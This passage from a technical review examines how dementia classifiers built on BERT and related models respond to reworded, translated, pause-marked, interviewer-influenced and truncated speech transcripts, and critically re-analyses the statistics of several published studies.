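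Replacing the same share of words with word2vec's suggestions left BERT's accuracy at 40 out of 48, which Novikova counted as robust behaviour. But BERT labelled four more people as impaired, correctly for two patients and wrongly for two healthy people.

If rewording steadily damaged the classifier, replacing more words should do more damage. The results show no such trend:

| Share of words replaced | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
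|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with synonyms | 37 | 36 | 37 | 36 | 36 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 37 |
| Correct with similar words | 40 | 39 | 39 | 39 | 39 | 40 | 34 | 36 | 37 |

BERT labelled more people correctly with 70% of the words replaced by synonyms than with 10%. With word2vec's suggestions, the number fell by six between 60% and 70% and then partly recovered at 80%. Replacing more words is unlikely to have made BERT more accurate. More plausibly, the result depends on which words the program happened to pick, and another random selection at the same level would have changed it by a few people. Repeating each level with, say, 20 random selections would show how much of the pattern is noise.

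The nominal levels may also overstate the differences between the edits. WordNet covers only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, not words such as "the" and "and", so a program can't replace 90% of an ordinary transcript with WordNet synonyms. Consistent with this, the earth mover's distance was 3.55 at 10% and 3.97 at 20%, then stayed between 3.86 and 4.33 up to 90%.

In 15 of the 18 versions with replaced words, the classifier labelled more people impaired than it did with the original text. It labelled the same number in two versions and fewer in one. The versions share the same speakers and the same model, so they aren't 18 independent results, but they suggest that unusual wording makes this classifier more likely to label someone impaired.

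Clumsy replacements are a simpler explanation than Novikova's, which is that substitutions help BERT detect patients by making the vocabulary more complex. More complex vocabulary is usually a sign of health, and in most versions the healthy speakers lost more correct labels than the patients gained. WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, so a program that ignores context could replace the boy's "stool" with "throne". That may also be why synonyms did more harm than word2vec's suggestions at levels up to 40%, although Novikova had expected the opposite.

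### More false positives among healthy women

Novikova found that BERT mislabelled healthy women more often than healthy men under every type of edit. With synonyms, the women's error rate was 14% higher on average (p < 0.005). BERT's error rates did not differ between men and women with Alzheimer's disease. Since the training and test sets are balanced by gender, Novikova concluded that BERT had a gender bias before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning did not remove it.

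The test set has only 13 healthy women and 11 healthy men. If the 14% means percentage points, the average results correspond to about four mislabelled women and two mislabelled men. A single comparison of 4 out of 13 with 2 out of 11 gives a p-value of about 0.65. The published p-value is much lower, probably because the test treated results for the same people at different levels of replacement as separate evidence. One or two women with scores near the threshold could explain the difference. The finding therefore can't establish a bias, but it is a good reason to check a larger group, since a real bias would send more healthy women for needless assessments.

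### Fluent rewriting with retrained classifiers

Replacing words with random synonyms often produces text that nobody would say. *Beyond surface form* instead used language models to rewrite the ADReSS descriptions in fluent English. Llama 3.3 turned each transcript into summaries of three lengths and a scene-by-scene storyboard of the main events. As an extreme case, one model drew a picture from each storyboard and another wrote a caption for the picture.

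The researchers trained a new BERT classifier on each version, so their results show how much evidence of the diagnosis survives in the new wording. Unlike Novikova's results, theirs show little about what happens to a finished screening tool, trained on the original text, when the wording changes. They also didn't count how many individual labels changed.

The table converts the average results of ten training runs into people, with 24 in each group.

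| Version | Patients labelled impaired | Healthy people labelled healthy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.7 | 18.8 | 0.80 |
| One-sentence summary | 16.7 | 16.8 | 0.70 |
| Medium summary | 13.4 | 18.9 | 0.67 |
| Long summary | 14.4 | 19.6 | 0.70 |
| Storyboard | 17.2 | 16.2 | 0.69 |
| Caption of a generated picture | 14.2 | 11.4 | 0.53 |

The paper describes the differences from the original as small, about 0.1 in either direction. In English, all of them were losses, and even with the best text version, between four and five fewer people out of 48 were classified correctly. The retrained classifiers also made different mistakes from Novikova's. With long summaries, they missed about five more patients and labelled slightly more healthy people correctly. A language model may make patients sound more like healthy people when it turns their halting descriptions into tidy sentences.

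The summaries removed a well-known clue, patients' heavier use of pronouns. In the original transcripts, patients averaged 1.10 pronouns per noun and healthy speakers 0.60. In the long summaries, the averages were 0.23 for patients and 0.21 for healthy speakers. A classifier could still label about 34 of the 48 people correctly, so what people said about the picture must carry evidence beyond pronouns and similar habits of wording.

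The rest of the original accuracy is harder to attribute to wording, because the rewriting probably removed content too. A one-sentence summary can't mention everything in a 100-word description. The researchers scored how close each version was in meaning to the original and treated scores above 0.6 as high. The English text versions scored between 0.59 and 0.67, close to that threshold. To separate the two explanations, annotators could mark the information units before and after rewriting, then compare only the transcripts that kept them all.

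The better results came from "The Dog Story", a Brazilian Portuguese collection in which 139 people told a story from seven pictures. The researchers translated these transcripts into English before GPT-4o rewrote them. Macro-F1 rose from 0.62 on the original Portuguese to 0.65 on the long summaries and 0.66 on the storyboards.

However, only 23 of the 139 speakers had Alzheimer's disease, and the classifier trained on the original text detected fewer than seven of them on average. Storyboards raised that average to between nine and ten, with about three more false positives among the 116 healthy speakers. The gain was statistically significant across the ten training runs, but those runs all used the same small group of patients. With one-sentence summaries, the classifier detected only two patients.

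Translation alone also raised macro-F1 slightly, to 0.64. To test whether English BERT was simply a better model, the researchers translated the English text back into Portuguese and trained a Portuguese classifier on it. Its macro-F1 was 0.634, still above the 0.616 for the original text. They read the new texts and found them more fluent, with fewer of the patients' irregularities. They suggest that removing these irregularities may have made differences in meaning easier to learn. In Novikova's experiment, translation into German and back reduced the number of correct labels by four, but that BERT model had not been trained on back-translated text.

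### Masking the words that an explanation picks out

Researchers often use an explanation method to find which words a classifier relies on. If the method is right, hiding the words it marks as evidence of dementia should lower the dementia score. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, tested this on three versions of BERT. They trained each version with five random seeds and evaluated it on the 48 ADReSS speakers.

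The first version, an ordinary fine-tuned classifier, had an accuracy of 80.8%. The second placed the transcript between two short phrases about the task and the diagnosis, and had the same accuracy. The third, which was prompt-based, used the same phrases but had to fill in a missing diagnosis word, such as "healthy" or "dementia", and reached 82.9%. All three were trained on the ADReSS training set and 105 interviews from another collection.

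The researchers used Integrated Gradients to explain the scores. It moves in small steps from an empty version of the text to the real one and credits each word with a share of the change in the score. They then masked the words that received the most credit for a dementia prediction and measured how far the predicted probability of dementia fell.

| Share of words masked | Ordinary classifier | With added phrases | Prompt-based |
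|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 points | 3.0 points | 0.8 points |
| 20% | 1.4 points | 4.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 0.7 points | 2.6 points | −3.2 points |

These effects are small for words that are supposed to be the main evidence. Masking half the words lowered the ordinary classifier's probability less than masking 5% did, and it raised the prompt-based version's probability by 3.2 points. The 50% results are weaker evidence of how much particular words matter than the 5% results, because a transcript with half its words hidden is unlike anything in the training data.

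Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also masked the words and then restored 20% of them, which raised the probability by about 8 points in the ordinary classifier but lowered it by 3.5 points in the prompt-based one. By the paper's definitions, removing and restoring the same words should give the same number, so the restoration test probably started from a more heavily masked transcript. The words marked in the prompt-based version didn't behave like evidence of dementia in either test.

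The explanation methods also gave conflicting results. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde applied SHAP to one of the five prompt-based models and compared the results with the average from Integrated Gradients. Of the 20 words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest for or against dementia, SHAP gave only 11 the same direction, about as many as expected by chance. "Cookies" counted towards dementia with one method and against it with the other. "Okay" was the strongest word against dementia in the prompt-based version, but Samanta's word-counting classifier, trained on recognised text, weighted it heavily towards Alzheimer's.

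A list of important words from such a method is therefore a poor guide to which recognition errors will flip a label. The study reports average changes in probability, not how many people would have received a different label.

The three versions often gave different labels for the same transcript. The number of people labelled correctly by the ordinary and prompt-based classifiers differed by one on average, but the two disagreed on 45 of 240 decisions (19%). The ordinary classifier and the one with added phrases were equally accurate but disagreed on 14 decisions (6%). Those two were trained separately, so the added phrases may not explain all of the disagreement.

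### Translation into another language

Translation changes every word and much of the grammar but is meant to keep the meaning. In *Forgotten Words*, Floresca, Hao and colleagues (2026) had people translate 2,000 DementiaBank transcripts, half from patients and half from healthy speakers, into Filipino. They asked the translators to keep repetitions, hesitations and broken sentences, which machine translation tends to remove or correct.

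BERT trained on the English transcripts had a macro-F1 of 0.952 in English and 0.455 in Filipino. On the Filipino transcripts, it labelled almost every patient as impaired, but also about 88% of healthy speakers. The paper's text gives a sensitivity of 93% in Filipino, but this appears to be the English figure. Only a sensitivity close to 100% fits the reported accuracy of 56.1% and the F1 of 0.216 for healthy speakers.

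This resembles the drift towards "impaired" in Novikova's experiment, but unfamiliar text doesn't always have that effect. BERT trained on the Filipino translations and tested on English labelled almost all healthy speakers correctly but missed 54.5% of the patients. The direction of the error depends on the classifier and its training text, so a clinic can't assume that a classifier will still detect patients when the language changes.

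XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on text in 100 languages, did far better, reaching 0.936 in Filipino after training on the English transcripts. That figure is probably too high. Floresca and colleagues trained the model on nine tenths of the English transcripts and tested it on all of the Filipino ones, so about 90% of the test transcripts were translations of labelled descriptions in its training data, and it could have recognised some of them. Training on both languages gave even higher scores, around 0.97, but the paper describes no step that kept a transcript and its translation in the same part of the split.

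In *Multilingual Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech*, Abdelhalim, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) report keeping each participant on one side of the split. They used XLM-RoBERTa with the English Pitt transcripts, Arabic and Hindi translations of them, and some Chinese data. For each language, they compared a model trained only on that language with one trained only on the other three.

| Test language | F1, trained on that language | F1, trained on the others |
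|---|---|---|
| English | 85% | 76% |
| Arabic | 82% | 71% |
| Hindi | 82% | 61% |

The losses of 9 to 21 points are a better guide to how a multilingual model performs on a new language than Floresca and colleagues' result. Abdelhalim and colleagues also report an F1 of 96% in Chinese, but every speaker in their Chinese data had dementia, so a program that labelled everyone impaired would have scored 100%.

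The Filipino, Arabic and Hindi transcripts all began as English speech, so they can't show how dementia affects people who speak those languages. A translator can copy a repeated phrase, but an Arabic speaker who can't find a word may make a mistake that has no English equivalent. A practical alternative is to translate a patient's speech into English and use an English classifier. Shakeri, Farmanbar and Balog (2025) tried this in *MultiConAD* with recordings and transcripts from 16 collections in English, Spanish, Chinese and Greek. They concluded that translation helped in some cases and introduced errors in others, including Greek.

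### Rewriting to hide signs of dementia

Some researchers reword transcripts to make classifiers fail, so that companies or employers can't infer dementia from ordinary recordings. *DiDOTS* (Woszczyk and Demetriou, 2024) trained a small language model to rewrite sentences more clearly while keeping their meaning. The model removed 95% of the interjections and lowered the share of adverbs by 58%. *ClaritySpeech* (Woszczyk, Aloufi and Demetriou, 2025) applied the same kind of rewriting to the output of speech recognition, then used software to read the new text aloud in an imitation of the speaker's voice.

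Both studies tested existing classifiers and classifiers retrained on a mixture of original and rewritten material. The figures are F1 scores. For the new-voice system, they are averages over classifiers that used text, sound or both.

| What changed | Data | Classifier | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten, classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | ADReSS | BERT | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
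| Text | ADReSS | SVM | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Text | ADReSSo | BERT | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Text | ADReSSo | SVM | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Text and voice | ADReSS | Average | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Text and voice | ADReSSo | Average | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Rewriting sharply lowered detection by classifiers that hadn't seen such text. Retraining recovered about two thirds of BERT's drop on ADReSS, and about three quarters of the average drop when the voice was changed too, so much of the evidence remained in a form that the original classifiers couldn't use. In the new-voice system, rewriting accounted for most of the protection against text classifiers. Their average F1 on ADReSS, over existing and retrained versions, was 0.59 with rewriting, 0.68 without it, and 0.72 on the original material.

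These scores were low even before the rewriting because the classifiers classified single sentences or short segments. Patients produced 46% of the ADReSS test sentences in Woszczyk and Demetriou's study, so labelling every sentence impaired would give an F1 of 0.63 for the dementia class, nearly the same as BERT's 0.65. The fall to 0.37 means that BERT labelled far fewer of the patients' sentences impaired after the rewriting, not that it became worse than guessing.

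A whole description may also reveal more than a single sentence does. The 500 test sentences include about ten from each speaker, and a classifier that is only slightly better than chance on each sentence can become fairly accurate by combining them. Neither study tested this, so someone who talks for a minute is probably less protected than the table indicates.

The rewriting also sometimes changed the meaning. Volunteers gave Woszczyk and Demetriou's small model 3.75 out of 5 for preserving meaning. About 4% of outputs from the larger language models the researchers tested failed in some way, excluding outputs from prompts that included example sentences. In one case, "looks like they dried" became "looks well-hydrated".

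Dictation and note-taking tools also remove interjections and tidy up sentences, so they could unintentionally affect a screening programme's results. If a clinic passed their output to a classifier trained on verbatim transcripts, the classifier would most likely miss more patients with dementia.

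## Pauses, punctuation and the interviewer's words

Human transcribers also decide what to leave out. Two people who hear every word of a recording correctly can still produce different transcripts if one keeps every "um", silence and repetition and the other tidies the sentences. They may also differ on whether to include the interviewer's words.

Suppose a speaker stumbles over a sentence about the boy and the cookie jar. All three of these invented transcripts are correct:

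| Convention | Transcript | Words | Different words / all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAT codes | the [/] the boy is [/] is (..) &-um taking cakes [//] cookies (.) from the jar | 12 | 0.75 |
| Words with pause marks | the the boy is is . um taking cakes cookies , from the jar | 12 | 0.75 |
| Tidy text | The boy is taking cookies from the jar. | 8 | 0.88 |

In CHAT, "[/]" follows a repeated word and "[//]" follows a word that the speaker then corrects. The code "&-" marks a filler, and dots in round brackets mark a pause, with more dots for a longer one. Other codes mark wrong or unintelligible words. In the second version, a comma marks a short pause and a full stop marks a longer one. In the tidy version, a full stop only ends a sentence.

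The tidy version has a word error rate of 33% against the full wording because it omits four of the 12 words, even though none were misheard. Its vocabulary also looks more varied, which usually counts as a sign of health. If the interviewer then asks "anything else?", CHAT puts the question on a separate line with a speaker label, while Whisper would add it to the text without a label.

Studies of the same recordings differ on whether to keep pauses and corrections in the transcripts. *MMSE-Calibrated Few-Shot Prompting for Alzheimer's Detection* (2025) used the CHAT transcripts of ADReSS because they retain pauses, repetitions and corrections. *Linguistic Features Extracted by GPT-4 Improve Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2024) reduced the same transcripts to plain words and removed the interviewer's words.

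### Deleting "um" and adding silences

When Novikova deleted every "um" and "uh" from the test transcripts, BERT still correctly labelled the same number of patients and the same number of healthy people. The deletion moved BERT's representations almost as far as deleting the objects did, but apparently not in a direction that mattered for the diagnosis.

Silent pauses seem more useful. *Integrating Pause Information with Word Embeddings in Language Models* (2025) measured the gaps between words in the ADReSSo recordings. Most gaps were close to zero, but patients had more pauses above 0.8 seconds, and their pauses were longer.

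In *Alzheimer Disease Classification through ASR-based Transcriptions* (2023), Gómez-Zaragozá, Wills and colleagues tested whether such pauses help a classifier. They trained the classifiers on the 108 ADReSS training speakers and tested them on the usual 48, using both manual transcripts and the output of Whisper's large model. A neural network read the text with each pause replaced by one of three punctuation marks, chosen by the pause's length. Two simpler classifiers used the percentages of words in various categories, plus the speech rate and the number and length of pauses. The table gives the number of people classified correctly.

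| Classifier | Transcript | Words only | With ordinary punctuation | With pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Manual | 38 | 37 | 41 |
| Neural network | Whisper | 35 | 36 | 40 |
| SVM | Manual | 34 | 32 | 37 |
| SVM | Whisper | 36 | 32 | 38 of 47 |
| Nearest neighbours | Manual | 32 | 33 | 34 |
| Nearest neighbours | Whisper | 31 | 30 | 39 of 47 |

Two of the published percentages are possible only with a test set of 47, so one patient was probably missing from those runs. Including pauses increased the number of people classified correctly in all six comparisons, usually by two to five. Each gain is small enough to be due to chance, and the comparisons aren't independent because they use the same speakers, but the consistency makes a real benefit likely. Ordinary punctuation had no consistent effect.

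These gains don't conflict with Novikova's result. Novikova deleted fillers, which are sounds, while Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues added marks for silences and kept the fillers in their manual transcripts. Novikova also changed only the test transcripts, without retraining the classifier, whereas Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues trained a new classifier for each version of the transcripts. A classifier can use a pause mark only if it has learned in training how the mark relates to dementia. BERT's vocabulary has no entries for pauses of different lengths, so *Infusing Acoustic Pause Context into Text-Based Dementia Assessment* (2024) had to add and train them.

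That explains why pause marks need retraining, but it doesn't fully explain why deleting fillers had no effect. Novikova's training transcripts presumably contained "um" and "uh" too, so BERT could have learned from them. Perhaps 108 speakers were too few for it to learn much about fillers, or the fillers added no useful information beyond the other words. Someone could test this by training one classifier with fillers and one without, then running both on both kinds of transcript.

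The largest reported gain from pauses is also the least convincing. In *Dementia Detection by In-Text Pause Encoding*, Soleimani, Guo and colleagues replaced CHAT's pause symbols in the Pitt transcripts with made-up words such as "LoPause". BERT was 56% accurate without pauses, 74% with the new words where the pauses occurred, and 86% with all of them listed in order at the end of the text. But 305 of the 548 recordings came from the dementia group, so labelling every recording as dementia would also have been 56% accurate, and BERT usually does far better than that on plain Cookie Theft transcripts. The model without pauses had apparently failed to learn, and most of the 30-point gain may come from fixing that failure.

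### One misplaced pause

A classifier that has learned to use pause marks can also make mistakes when those marks change. Zhu, Tran and colleagues measured this on the 71 ADReSSo test speakers in *Towards Interpretability of Speech Pause in Dementia Detection Using Adversarial Learning* (2021). They transcribed the recordings with wav2vec2, estimated the pauses from its output, and added them as punctuation to the text given to BERT.

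They then attacked the trained classifier. For each test transcript, a program tried every way of adding, deleting or replacing a single mark, without changing the words, and kept the change that most reduced support for the correct label. With one mark changed per transcript, accuracy fell from 82–83% to 70–72%, so the classifier mislabelled another seven to nine people. Further changes lowered accuracy much more.

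This is a worst case because the program always chose the most damaging of the roughly 100 places where a mark could go in a 100-word transcript. A recogniser that misjudged a single pause would rarely do as much harm, though it could misjudge many pauses in the same recording.

Zhu and colleagues attacked ten trained classifiers in the version where full stops were the only marks. The most damaging change was adding a full stop in 357 of 360 cases for healthy speakers, and deleting one in 242 of 332 cases for patients. The classifier was especially sensitive to pauses between "is" and another verb, as in "is … drying". In the training data, long pauses there occurred only in patients' transcripts.

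The same punctuation mark can mean different things in different transcripts. In Zhu and colleagues' system, a full stop marks a long silence, but in Whisper's output it ends a sentence. If a clinic replaced wav2vec2 with Whisper and kept the old classifier, a healthy person who spoke ten sentences could appear to have made ten long pauses. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that this would push scores towards "impaired".

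### Repetitions that recognisers leave out

Speech recognisers often drop fillers, repetitions and corrections, because most users want readable text. In *How You Say It Matters*, Farzana, Deshpande and Parde (2022) tested a Google recogniser designed for phone calls on ADReSS. It made errors on 78.8% of the disfluent words (fillers, repetitions and words the speaker then corrected) and on 50.2% of the fluent ones.

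Farzana and colleagues counted 238 repetitions and corrections by patients and 127 by healthy speakers, so these words can help a classifier tell the two groups apart. The widest gap was in single repeated words, with 96 by patients and 29 by healthy speakers. The researchers then removed repetitions and corrections from the manual transcripts, retrained BERT on the edited text, and tested it by cross-validation on the 108 training speakers.

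| Transcript | Accuracy | People correct, out of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, complete | 84.3% | 91 |
| Repetitions removed | 79.7% | 86 |
| Corrections removed | 78.7% | 85 |
| Both removed | 78.7% | 85 |
| Both removed by automatic tagging | 81.3% | 88 |
| Google's recogniser | 67.0% | 72 |

The loss of six people is modest but larger than the variation between the three runs, which had a standard deviation of about two people. The automatic tagger did less harm, probably because it missed at least half of the corrected words. Dropped disfluencies can explain only part of the loss with Google's recogniser, which also got most of the other words wrong.

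Removing repetitions also changes measures of vocabulary. Farzana and colleagues found that transcripts with more disfluencies had lower type-token ratios (a correlation of −0.55). A recogniser that removes disfluencies therefore makes a patient's vocabulary look richer, and this may produce a healthier score even if the classifier doesn't count repetitions directly.

In *Towards Disfluency Features for Speech Technology Based Automatic Dementia Classification*, Thomas, Hollands and colleagues compared hand-marked disfluencies with automatically detected ones. A phonetician who didn't know the diagnoses marked pauses, repetitions, drawn-out sounds and speech errors in recordings from 15 healthy people and 10 people with dementia. Classification was 88.8% accurate with the hand-marked disfluencies and 78.4% accurate with the automatically detected ones. That difference amounts to between two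 and three of the 25 people, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with Farzana and colleagues' result.

### More prompting for patients

A transcript of a picture description can also include the words of the interviewer, who explains the task, sometimes says "okay", and may encourage someone who has stopped talking. *Is There Anything Else?* (2025) compared how often interviewers spoke in the Pitt corpus and in the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study.

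The Pitt sample had 214 transcripts from people with probable Alzheimer's disease and 182 from healthy people. The Wisconsin sample had 1,169 participants. The researchers labelled 152 of them as having dementia because of their poor scores on a test of naming items in a category. A turn here means one utterance.

| Collection | Group | Interviewer's turns | Participant's turns |
|---|---|---|---|
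| Pitt | Dementia | 6.10 | 13.54 |
| Pitt | Healthy | 3.16 | 13.55 |
| Wisconsin | Dementia | 0.82 | 11.97 |
| Wisconsin | Healthy | 0.75 | 14.39 |

Interviewers in Pittsburgh spoke almost twice as often with patients as with healthy speakers, although both groups took the same number of turns. They also spoke more to people with lower MMSE scores. The researchers think the interviewers were trying to get enough speech from people who were struggling. Interviewers asked "anything else?" 18 times with patients and 10 times with healthy people. That difference is far too small to account for three extra turns per recording, so most of the extra turns must be other remarks.

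The Wisconsin interviewers hardly spoke to either group, possibly because they followed a stricter procedure. The group labelled as having dementia may also have needed less help, since its members had no clinical diagnosis and were probably less impaired than the Pitt patients.

To test whether the interviewer's behaviour affects the usual language measures, the researchers selected Pitt patients and healthy speakers with similar education and similar numbers of interviewer turns. This left 167 transcripts in each group. The gap in interviewer turns narrowed but remained, at 4.38 against 3.34. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict dementia from the participant's words, the number of interviewer turns, and combinations of the two.

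More interviewer turns went with a higher predicted probability of dementia. With more turns, pronoun use also separated the groups less well, while vocabulary variety separated them better. As the interviewer spoke more, the probability rose from about 0.1 to 0.8 for a participant who used few pronouns, but fell slightly from near 0.8 for one who used many. Over ten interviewer turns, it rose from about 0.5 to nearly 0.95 for a participant with a low type-token ratio (less varied vocabulary) and fell from 0.5 to 0.35 for one with a high ratio.

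The model was 67% accurate on held-out Pitt transcripts and 59% accurate on the Wisconsin ones. Only 13% of the Wisconsin participants it flagged were in the dementia group, the same share as in the whole Wisconsin sample, so flagging people at random would have worked as well. The two collections also differ in their participants and in how researchers assigned the labels, so the interviewers may not explain the failure. The researchers note that their design can't show that interviewers cause the differences in patients' language. A patient who speaks poorly may instead prompt the interviewer to say more.

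The imbalance probably affects much of the field. *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (Sun, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ADReSS and ADReSSo recordings all come from Pitt. The organisers did not match the two groups by how much the interviewer said.

A transcript without the interviewer's words can still reflect when the interviewer spoke. Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues kept only the participant's words in the manual transcripts but measured the pauses in the full recordings. If the interviewer spoke for three seconds, that stretch may have counted as a long pause by the participant. Pause marks could therefore have helped partly because interviewers spoke more often to patients.

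### Diagnosing people from the interviewer's side

Pérez-Toro, Bayerl and colleagues (2021), in *Influence of the Interviewer on the Automatic Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease*, tested directly whether the interviewer's speech reveals the diagnosis. They used the 166 ADReSSo training recordings, separated the speakers with the time marks supplied by the organisers, and transcribed the speech with Amazon's recogniser. These are the best cross-validation accuracies for each kind of input:

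| Speech used | Words | Sound | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 81.3% | 81.1% | 85.5% |
| Participant only | 78.3% | 74.7% | 82.5% |
| Interviewer only | 70.6% | 77.8% | 76.5% |

A classifier given only the interviewer's words labelled about 70% of participants correctly, compared with about 57% if everyone had been labelled impaired. Using both speakers' words instead of the participant's alone raised accuracy by three percentage points, or five people.

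Pérez-Toro and colleagues write that eight recordings had no marked interviewer speech, leaving 158. But their percentages fit 153 recordings, from all 87 patients and 66 of the 79 healthy speakers. If 153 is right, every recording without marked interviewer speech came from a healthy person, so the absence of an interviewer in a transcript would itself suggest that the speaker is healthy.

The results from sound are harder to interpret. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained an audio model on Pitt participants' speech, and it was 83.1% accurate on the interviewers' speech. Another model was 98.9% accurate on silences alone. Background noise in the original recordings evidently differed between patients and healthy people, and noise reduction lowered the accuracy on silences to 63.1%. ADReSSo's audio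 had already gone through noise reduction, but some of the difference in noise may remain. Transcripts don't include background noise, though it can cause recognition errors, so the 70.6% from words is better evidence that interviewers behaved differently.

In an invented example, a word-counting classifier learns a weight of +0.3 for each "okay" because interviewers said it about six times to patients and three times to healthy people. Its label can then change even when the participant's own words stay the same. A healthy woman whose interviewer says "okay" three times has a total z of −0.5 and is labelled "healthy". With a more talkative interviewer who says it six times, her total rises by 0.9 to +0.4, and the label flips to "impaired". A patient also has a total of +0.4, which includes 1.8 from the interviewer's six "okay"s. If the clinic starts removing the interviewer's words, that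 total falls to −1.4, and the classifier misses the patient.

### When software confuses the speakers

Removing the interviewer's speech before training avoids this problem, but it requires knowing who is speaking. Pérez-Toro and colleagues had time marks for each speaker. A clinic wouldn't have these, so it would need speaker diarisation, software that divides a recording by voice.

Using automatic diarisation to remove the interviewer can do more harm than leaving the interviewer in. *Leveraging Cascaded Binary Classification and Multimodal Fusion for Dementia Detection* (2025) found that diarisation often assigned large parts of the participant's speech to the interviewer, so deleting those parts would remove real content from the description. The paper then compared recordings with the interviewer removed by hand to unedited ones, found little difference in performance, and left the interviewer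 in. *Linguistic and Audio Embedding-Based Machine Learning for Alzheimer's Dementia* (2025) also skipped diarisation, because the interviewer said very little in its recordings. Leaving the interviewer in is reasonable for recordings like these, but less so for Pitt, where the interviewer produced nearly a third of the utterances in patients' recordings.

Even after separating the voices correctly, the software must identify which one is the participant. Wang, Bhati and colleagues (2025), in *Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models*, used hour-long cognitive tests from the Framingham Heart Study and labelled the first voice as the interviewer and every later one as the participant. If the participant spoke first, this rule would swap the two, and a program that kept only the "participant" would pass the interviewer's questions to the classifier.

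### "Tell", "going" and "picture"

The interviewer's speech may also explain some odd entries in Samanta's list of words that indicate Alzheimer's disease. The strongest indicators included "going" (+0.17), "okay" (+0.15), "happening" (+0.14), "tell" (+0.12) and "picture" (+0.11). Samanta interprets such words as signs of vague, hesitant speech, but they also resemble the task instruction, and *Is There Anything Else?* lists "what's going on in this picture" and "okay" among the interviewers' typical remarks.

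The two-word phrases are stronger evidence than the single words. Samanta's program discards common words such as "me", "what" and "in", so an instruction like "tell me what's going on in this picture" would become "tell going picture". The two pairs in that phrase, "tell going" and "going picture", are both on the list, with weights of +0.08 and +0.11. A participant could easily say "going" or "okay" while describing the scene, but would have little reason to say anything that would produce either pair.

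Samanta doesn't describe removing the interviewer's speech. Zhu and colleagues also found the phrase "the picture … tell me" in their ADReSSo transcripts and attributed it to the interviewer. The interviewer's words were therefore very probably in Samanta's data. We can only infer that some of the weights come from those words, because Samanta didn't record who said each word.

An instruction given to everyone in the same way would not help tell the groups apart. It could help if it were missing more often from healthy people's transcripts or if interviewers repeated it to patients. Pérez-Toro and colleagues used the same 166 recordings, and their figures fit the first explanation because the recordings without interviewer speech all seem to have come from healthy people. The instruction would also make up a larger share of a short description than of a long one.

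The weights for "tell", "going", "picture" and the two pairs add up to about 0.60, so if each had a value of 1 in someone's transcript, removing that sentence would lower a total z of 0.4 to −0.2. The score would fall from 0.60 to 0.45, and the label would change from "impaired" to "healthy". Samanta could check the explanation by using the time marks that come with ADReSSo to delete the interviewer's speech, then retraining. If "tell going" and "going picture" disappeared from the list, they came from the interviewer. If "okay" and "going" kept their weights, patients were probably saying them too.

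## Shortened speech samples

A recording can end before the speaker has finished if the app stops after a minute or the connection drops. Some people also stop early unless an interviewer prompts them to go on, and software can cut a complete transcript that is too long for the model. A cut leaves the beginning intact and removes the rest, whereas random word deletion removes words throughout the transcript.

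Cookie Theft descriptions are short. In ADReSS, they average 99 words for patients and 116 for healthy speakers, with a wide spread in both groups. Ambadi and colleagues found that unimpaired people named only about two more information units than impaired people, so cutting two units from a healthy speaker's description can lower the count to that of a typical patient.

BERT can process at most 512 tokens (words or word fragments) at once, which is enough for these descriptions but not for longer tests. *Spoken Language Biomarkers for Detecting Cognitive Impairment* (2017) used 92 examinations from the Framingham Heart Study that averaged 65 minutes and 2,496 words. BERT could process no more than a fifth of such a transcript, and if the program kept only the beginning, the later tests would be left out. In *BERT for Long Documents* (2022), which assigned diagnosis codes to medical notes,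 raising the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens increased F1 from 0.41 to 0.47.

### Measures that depend on length

Some measures change with the length of a sample, even for the same speaker. The best-known example is the type-token ratio (different words divided by all words). Suppose someone says "the boy is taking a cookie and the girl is asking for a cookie the mother is drying a dish and the water is running". The table shows the ratio if the recording stops after "taking a cookie", after "asking for a cookie", or at the end.

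| Recording stops after | Words | Different words | Type-token ratio | Moving average, ten-word window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "taking a cookie" | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | Too short |
| "asking for a cookie" | 14 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| "water is running" | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

The ratio falls because words like "the" and "is" keep coming back while new words become rarer. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) gives a formula for this fall in very long texts:

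type-token ratio = α × L^(β − 1)

L is the number of words, and α and β are constants fitted to the texts, with β below 1. If β were 0.7, halving a text would multiply the ratio by 2^0.3, or 1.23, so a ratio of 0.50 would become 0.62. This is only a rough guide for a 100-word description.

Shortening a speech sample makes the speaker's vocabulary look richer, which usually counts as a sign of health, but it also removes information units, which makes the description look impaired. The classifier's label could change in either direction, depending on how much weight it gives to each measure.

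Raw counts also fall when a speech sample is shortened. *A 60-second interpretable voice model for early dementia screening* (Mekulu, Aqlan and Yang, 2026) presents a logistic regression that uses only eight measures, including the total numbers of nouns and adverbs. The model converts each count to standard deviations and gives the noun count a weight of +0.30. If the standard deviation were eight nouns, cutting ten nouns from a transcript would lower the weighted sum (z) by 0.30 × 10/8, or about 0.38. That would lower a score of 0.45 to 0.36, just below the model's threshold of 0.37. Losing adverbs, which have a weight of −0.25, would offset part of the fall. The published weights treat more nouns as evidence of dementia, although patients usually use fewer, so the signs may be reversed. If so, the cut would raise the score.

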